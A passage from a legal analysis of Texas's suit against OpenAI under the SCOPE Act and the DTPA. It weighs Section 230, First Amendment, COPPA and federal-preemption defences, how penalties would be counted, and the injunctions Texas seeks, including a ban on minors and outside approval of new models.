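Douglas took the test for such duties from *A.B. v. Salesforce* (2024), which the rehearing order did not vacate. According to Douglas, the court in *Salesforce* allowed a claim that a software company had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking by supplying tools to a website that carried trafficking ads. The company's software was connected to harmful posts, but the claim did not treat the company as the publisher of those posts.

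A Collin County judge would give more weight to *In re Facebook* (2021), a Texas Supreme Court decision. Three young women alleged that traffickers had found them through Facebook and Instagram. The court held that Section 230 barred their negligence and product liability claims, but it let them proceed under a Texas trafficking statute because that claim concerned Facebook's own conduct. OpenAI could point out that the court distinguished between a company's acts and its failures to act, and that failing to verify a parent is a failure to act. But the court was considering failures to protect users from other people's messages, and a missing identity check doesn't involve messages.

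Parents' access to their children's data is the closest to a borderline case, because it could require OpenAI to hand over conversations. But OpenAI would not have to edit those conversations to give a verified parent a copy.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

OpenAI has apparently raised the First Amendment in at least one of the Florida State cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that a victim's widow told the court the amendment could not protect the company.

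The best-known ruling on chatbots and the First Amendment is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech. She declined to rule that they were at that early stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

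*Garcia* is a weak precedent for either side. Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question. OpenAI could also supply the explanation she found missing by pointing out that its staff decide how ChatGPT should handle subjects such as suicide and politics and train it accordingly, which resembles an editorial policy. Texas would reply that nobody at OpenAI chose the words of any particular answer.

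OpenAI would have to be careful in combining this argument with Section 230. Douglas thought that a social network could rely on both protections because it chooses the posts but does not write them. It is harder for OpenAI to argue both that an answer is its own expression and that someone else provided it.

Whether ChatGPT is a speaker hardly matters to the age-verification and parental-control claims, because teenagers have a right to read. They use ChatGPT to learn about history, religion and their own health, and a state that kept them from doing so would raise a First Amendment problem even if a machine wrote the words.

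### Do age and parental rules restrict speech?

Some of the SCOPE Act's rules affect what people can read much more than others. Age registration has little effect on it, and the Act does not stop OpenAI from letting people use ChatGPT without an account. A teenager who does not want to give her age can therefore still ask her question, which makes the law less protective of children but easier to defend.

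Parental time limits affect speech most directly. OpenAI could cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. California argued that the ban helped parents, who could still buy the games for their children. The Court rejected that argument, partly because the state had imposed its own judgment and left parents to make exceptions. The SCOPE Act requires OpenAI to let parents limit their child's time on ChatGPT, but no limit applies unless a parent sets one, so *Brown* helps OpenAI less than it first appears to.

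It would help much more against an order barring minors from ChatGPT altogether, which Florida has requested and Texas also wants. Such an order would leave parents no choice and cut teenagers off from much speech they have a right to receive.

OpenAI might cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) against the limits on sharing and selling data. In that case, the Supreme Court treated a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records for drug marketing as a restriction on speech, and struck it down. But Vermont had singled out marketers and left many other people free to use the same records. The Texas rule covers sharing of a known minor's information more generally, with exceptions for purposes such as security and police investigations. It looks more like an ordinary privacy law, though OpenAI could object that it applies only to some kinds of service.

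### The app store order

The most useful recent ruling for Texas is a Fifth Circuit panel's June 4, 2026 decision to let the state enforce a different law, the App Store Accountability Act, during an appeal. That law requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Pitman had applied strict scrutiny and blocked it in December 2025, in a second case called *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*.

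The panel thought the law faced intermediate scrutiny at most, because app store listings propose commercial transactions. It applied this reasoning even to free apps, because users provide their data in exchange. It added in a footnote that the law "may not regulate speech at all." AP's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026) reported that Justice Samuel Alito declined to intervene on July 6. He gave no reasons, so his decision is little evidence of the Supreme Court's view of the law.

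The panel's reasoning applies well to some SCOPE Act duties. The limits on data and purchases regulate the agreement between a teenager and OpenAI, much as the app store law regulates the agreement behind a download. The panel also considered the burden on companies minimal, partly because the app store law requires only "commercially reasonable" verification, the same phrase the SCOPE Act uses for verifying parents. The reasoning applies less well to time limits, because an hour spent asking ChatGPT about the French Revolution is not a commercial transaction in the same sense as downloading an app.

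OpenAI could try to distinguish the order by reviving Pitman's 2024 finding that the SCOPE Act's exemptions discriminate by content. The June panel rejected a similar argument about the app store law, whose exceptions for emergency services and standardized tests apply only to its parental-consent rules. The SCOPE Act's exemptions determine which services most of the Act covers, so the panel's answer does not settle whether they discriminate by content.

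OpenAI also has an advantage over the trade groups, which challenged the whole Act in advance. As a defendant, it could make the narrower argument that Texas may not apply particular duties to ChatGPT. If the court applied strict scrutiny, Texas would have to explain why a teenager's data needs protection on a chatbot with group chats but not on a sports site with a comment section.

Still, a court would probably uphold the requirements for parental tools and proof of parenthood, applying intermediate scrutiny if it applied any heightened scrutiny at all. The June order supports that prediction but does not settle it, because it is a preliminary ruling, Judge Haynes agreed only with the result, and Texas state courts do not have to follow it.

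The app store law could also weaken one of OpenAI's defences under the SCOPE Act, because it requires stores to tell app developers which age group a user belongs to. If Apple or Google tells OpenAI that Carla, who registered as 19, is under 18, the company will find it much harder to argue that it has only a software estimate of her age. Carla can avoid the store's age report by using ChatGPT in a web browser.

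### Children's privacy law

COPPA could help OpenAI only if it overrides the Texas rules. The federal law bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent" with its treatment of the activities it regulates. OpenAI could argue that Congress chose to protect children under 13 and that Texas interfered with that choice by extending similar rules to everyone under 18.

The argument that COPPA preempts the SCOPE Act has little support where teenagers are concerned, because COPPA governs data collection from children under 13 and does not address what states may do for a 15-year-old. OpenAI's rules bar children under 13 from ChatGPT, so most of the Texas users it knows to be minors are presumably 13 or older.

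Even for younger children, a state rule can add to COPPA without being inconsistent with it. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, allowed families to bring state-law claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids. OpenAI might argue that Texas goes further by demanding proof of a parent's relationship to the child, but a company can satisfy both laws by doing the stricter check. COPPA also gives parents a right to review the information a company has collected from their child, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the SCOPE Act's similar right conflicts with federal policy.

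Florida has used COPPA against OpenAI, seeking an order to stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). In that case, OpenAI described the application of COPPA to AI services as a novel question. If it now told a Texas court that COPPA plainly governs ChatGPT and leaves no room for state law, Texas could point out that this conflicts with its position in the Florida case.

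### Federal moves against state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws, but it is not known to have done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed his advisers to draft legislation that would override such laws.

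An executive order cannot repeal a Texas statute, and this one does not give OpenAI a defence. It also told the advisers to leave state child-safety laws out of their proposal. Even a federal statute that overrode state AI regulation might not override the SCOPE Act, because the Act applies the same rules to social networks with no AI. That would depend on how Congress defined the laws it was overriding and whether it kept an exception for children.

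## Penalties and the orders Texas wants

If Texas overcomes OpenAI's defences and proves a violation of the SCOPE Act, the DTPA determines which remedies a court can impose. The state has asked for much more than the Act requires of any company, including an order to keep everyone under 18 in Texas off ChatGPT.

### Who can enforce the Act

Section 509.151 makes every SCOPE Act violation a deceptive practice under the DTPA, but "solely" for suits by the attorney general's consumer protection division. Consumers can normally sue for damages under the DTPA, and district attorneys can bring some cases, but neither can use it to enforce the SCOPE Act.

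Parents can also sue under section 509.152. If a violation affects a known minor, the minor's parent can ask a court to declare that the company broke the law or to order it to stop. The parent cannot get damages under the Act or bring a class action. The Texas statute on declarations lets judges award legal fees to a parent who asks for one, but few families would sue OpenAI for that. Parents whose children have been harmed are more likely to sue for negligence or over a defective product, which the Act does not prevent.

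The Texas Legislature's *Section 17.47. Restraining Orders* (2025) sets out the state's powers. The attorney general must normally contact a company at least seven days before suing and tell it in general terms what it has allegedly done wrong. The case can still go ahead if the company then stops the alleged conduct.

Penalties for past conduct may also remain available after the conduct has stopped. In 2025 the state was suing former congressman Beto O'Rourke under the DTPA over his fundraising for Democratic legislators who had left Texas. After the legislators returned, the Texas Attorney General (2025) told an appeals court that the state no longer wanted an injunction but still wanted penalties. On that view, even if OpenAI started verifying parents now, it could still owe penalties for the months when it did not.

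### What counts as one violation

The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. It was $20,000 until 2019, when the Texas Legislature halved it in *S.B. No. 2140*. Representative Holt proposed restoring the $20,000 maximum in 2025 in *H.B. No. 3081*. Texas is asking for $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, so the bill evidently did not become law.

The DTPA does not define a violation, so the total penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. Suppose 1,000 known minors in Texas each have an account linked to an adult whom OpenAI never verified.

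| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general practice of not verifying parents | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each account | 1,000 | $10 million |
| Each account, for each of two duties (identity and relationship) | 2,000 | $20 million |
| Each account and duty, on each of 100 days | 200,000 | $2 billion |

Counting violations by account fits the Act best. Section 509.101 requires a check "for each person" who wants to act as a parent, so a company that skips 1,000 checks has broken that requirement 1,000 times. Texas can argue for doubling the number because the section lists identity and relationship separately, though OpenAI would count both as one missing check. Counting by day has the least support because the DTPA has no provision like the one in Texas's environmental penalty law, which makes each day of a continuing violation a separate violation.

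Each account in the example has a linked adult because section 509.101(a) requires verification only when somebody tries to act as a parent. If Becca's mother never tries, OpenAI has not failed to verify her. The penalty therefore depends on how many Texas teenagers have linked accounts, which OpenAI has not published. That number is probably far smaller than the number of Texas teenagers on ChatGPT, since most families do not use parental controls.

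These are maximums, and the actual penalty could be much lower. In 1981 a federal appeals court agreed that Reader's Digest had broken a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order nearly 18 million times, once for every letter in a mass mailing. The penalty was $1.75 million, about ten cents a letter.

Texas has requested a jury, which would have to consider the seriousness of the violations, any earlier violations, the amount needed to deter future ones, the economic effect on the defendant, whether the defendant knew it was breaking the law, and anything else that justice requires. Some of these factors favor a smaller penalty, since no Texas court is known to have found an earlier violation by OpenAI, and the company had some reason to doubt that the Act covered a chatbot. But $20 million would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size.

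### What Texas is asking for

The table below combines the requests reported by Bot Mutiny, Smalley and Radar Digital. Its last two columns are a rough guide to whether each count could support the request if Texas proved it.

| Request | SCOPE Act count | DTPA count |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary and permanent injunctions | Yes, against violations of the Act | Yes, against deception |
| Civil penalties | Yes | Yes |
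| Disgorgement | Perhaps known minors' subscription fees | Perhaps money gained by deception |
| Attorneys' fees | Yes, if Texas wins a penalty | Yes, if Texas wins a penalty |
| No ChatGPT for minors in Texas | No | Doubtful |
| Adequate age verification | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Limits on features that encourage compulsive use | No, beyond parents' power to limit time | Possible |
| No tips on suicide, eating disorders or violence | Partly, but only under the blocked section 509.053 | Possible, with First Amendment problems |
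| Outside approval of new models | No | Doubtful |

Texas also seeks more than $1 million in monetary relief. Texas court rules require plaintiffs to choose a range, and this is the highest one, so the figure is not an estimate of what the case is worth.

Disgorgement means giving up the gains from unlawful conduct. Section 17.47, which does not use the word, lets a court compensate identifiable people for losses in the two years before the suit, or "restore money or property" that a defendant acquired unlawfully. This sounds more like refunds than a claim on OpenAI's profits, and people who use the free version have paid nothing to refund. The clearest case under the SCOPE Act would be a 17-year-old who paid for a subscription herself without a verified parent's permission. Texas similarly wants Discord to return revenue, according to Crowell & Moring.

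### Keeping minors off ChatGPT

The SCOPE Act lets minors use covered services under default limits and parental supervision, so it does not support a ban on them. Only section 509.057(b), part of the rule on largely sexual material, requires a provider to turn minors away.

The request also fits poorly with Texas's claim elsewhere in the count that OpenAI denies parents the tools to supervise their children on ChatGPT, because the order would keep children in Texas off ChatGPT altogether. A plaintiff may ask for alternative remedies, but a judge would want to know why the legislature's own remedy is not enough.

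Texas therefore needs the DTPA, which lets a court "restrain and prevent violations." Courts usually order a deceptive company to stop making the false claim or to disclose what it left out. In 2024, Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises hospital records. The company agreed to explain its accuracy figures and tell customers about known risks, but it did not have to withdraw the product.

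Texas has a respectable case for going further. It can argue that a warning is little use to a 13-year-old, and that OpenAI's safeguards have failed even in tests on accounts registered to teenagers. If so, OpenAI repeats the deception every day it offers ChatGPT to teenagers as a product with built-in protections. The word "prevent" suggests that a judge may act before the next violation. In *State v. Texas Pet Foods* (1979), a pollution case, the Texas Supreme Court held that judges need not weigh hardship to the defendant when a statute authorises the injunction. Federal courts have long let the FTC forbid somewhat more than the exact conduct it proved, so that a company cannot mislead people again in a slightly different way. The DTPA directs Texas courts to follow federal decisions, where possible, on what counts as deceptive, but it has no such instruction for remedies.

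OpenAI could, however, end the deception without ending teenagers' access. If it dropped the advertisements and told parents how often the safeguards fail, ChatGPT might be just as dangerous, but OpenAI would no longer be misleading anyone about the danger. In 2023, the FTC got the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to accept a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. But that was a settlement, and the FTC had accused Rite Aid of unfair practices, which the DTPA's general prohibition does not mention.

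A court could more easily justify a temporary ban, such as one that stops OpenAI from opening new accounts for known minors until it can verify their parents. That order would at least be tied to a duty in the Act, and OpenAI could end it by complying. A permanent ban on all minors would probably also require OpenAI to check the age of every adult user in Texas, and it would face the First Amendment objections that the Supreme Court accepted in *Brown*.

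### Approval of new models

Texas wants to stop OpenAI from releasing any new model to users in the state until an outside evaluator has reviewed its "safety guardrails" and approved it. Klibanoff and Smalley describe the evaluator as court-appointed, but Bot Mutiny quotes the wording as "approved by the Court," which could let the parties choose the candidates.

The SCOPE Act has no provision on approving models. It mentions outside review only in section 509.053, where hiring a third party to examine content filters is optional. The proposed order would also protect a much broader group than the Act does, since it would cover models that only adults use.

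Texas can fairly argue that it is better to check a model before release than to fine OpenAI afterwards. A new model can behave differently from the last one, so a statement about safety that is true in October may be false by December. OpenAI sees its own test results before release, and the public mostly does not. Fines may not deter OpenAI much either. Under section 17.47(e), a company that disobeys a DTPA injunction pays at most $50,000 for violations before the court's penalty order, and at most another $50,000 for later ones. A judge could also hold OpenAI in contempt.

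No Texas statute defines what the evaluator should count as a safe model. One evaluator might reject a model that gives any wrong medical answer, and another might accept it because it makes fewer mistakes than the model it replaces. The court would in effect be running a licensing system that the legislature never created. The DTPA lets a judge put a receiver in charge of assets, but only after a defendant has failed for three months to pay restitution. FTC orders often require outside assessments of a company's privacy practices, but those assessments normally cover a programme already in operation and do not give the assessor a veto over new products.

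The DTPA could more plausibly support an order about what OpenAI says. A judge could bar the company from calling a new model safe for teenagers unless competent test results support the claim, and could require it to publish the results. OpenAI could still release the model without the claim.

### Altman's personal liability

The DTPA allows suits against any "person," which the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* defines to include an individual. Altman is not liable for everything OpenAI does just because he is its chief executive, but he can be liable for what he does himself. *Miller v. Keyser*, which made agents liable for their own misrepresentations, involved a home builder's salesman who had misled buyers about the size of their lots. Texas courts also hold company employees liable for wrongful acts they direct or take part in.

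Texas would therefore have to identify false or misleading statements that Altman made or approved, or important facts that he helped to conceal. His 2015 remark at the top of the petition, that AI will probably end the world, is a poor example because it does not claim that ChatGPT is safe and was made seven years before ChatGPT existed. If Texas can point to later statements in which Altman reassured people, the remark might help show that he knew of risks when he made them.

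Altman could first argue that a Texas court has no jurisdiction over him. He lives in California, and OpenAI's business in Texas does not automatically count as his. Texas would need to connect its claims to something he personally did there or aimed at Texans, and an interview that anyone in the world could watch may not be enough. He would have to raise the objection before filing anything else, or he could lose it.

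His position is even better on the SCOPE Act count, because the Act's duties fall on the provider and he is probably not one. Texas does not need to sue him to make an injunction effective, since an injunction against a company also binds officers who know of it. Suing him puts his own money and reputation at stake, which may make a settlement more likely.

### If Texas won only on the SCOPE Act count

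Suppose a court decided that the Act covers all of ChatGPT, found the violations that the published evidence best supports, and rejected the first count. For known minors in Texas, OpenAI would have to:

- verify the identity of any adult who wants to act as a parent, and that adult's relationship to the child
- give verified parents controls that the child cannot end by unlinking the accounts, with a record of time spent
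- let those parents change each of the default limits, including the ones on purchases and data sharing
- stop selling subscriptions to minors without a verified parent's permission

If Texas also proved a violation of section 509.103, OpenAI would have to give verified parents a way to request their children's data, probably including saved chats. It would not have to check users' ages, close ChatGPT to people without accounts, or submit its models to anyone.

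OpenAI could make these changes only in Texas or, more simply, everywhere. It could also avoid most of them. If ChatGPT is a covered service only because of group chats, OpenAI could remove group chats in Texas. Its duties to known minors would then probably end, though the penalties for earlier violations would not. Private conversations, which worry Texas most, would continue as before. OpenAI could instead close the accounts of Texans who register as under 18 to avoid the trouble of verifying their parents. That would give Texas much of the ban it asked for, and minors who wanted to keep using ChatGPT would have a good reason to lie about their age.
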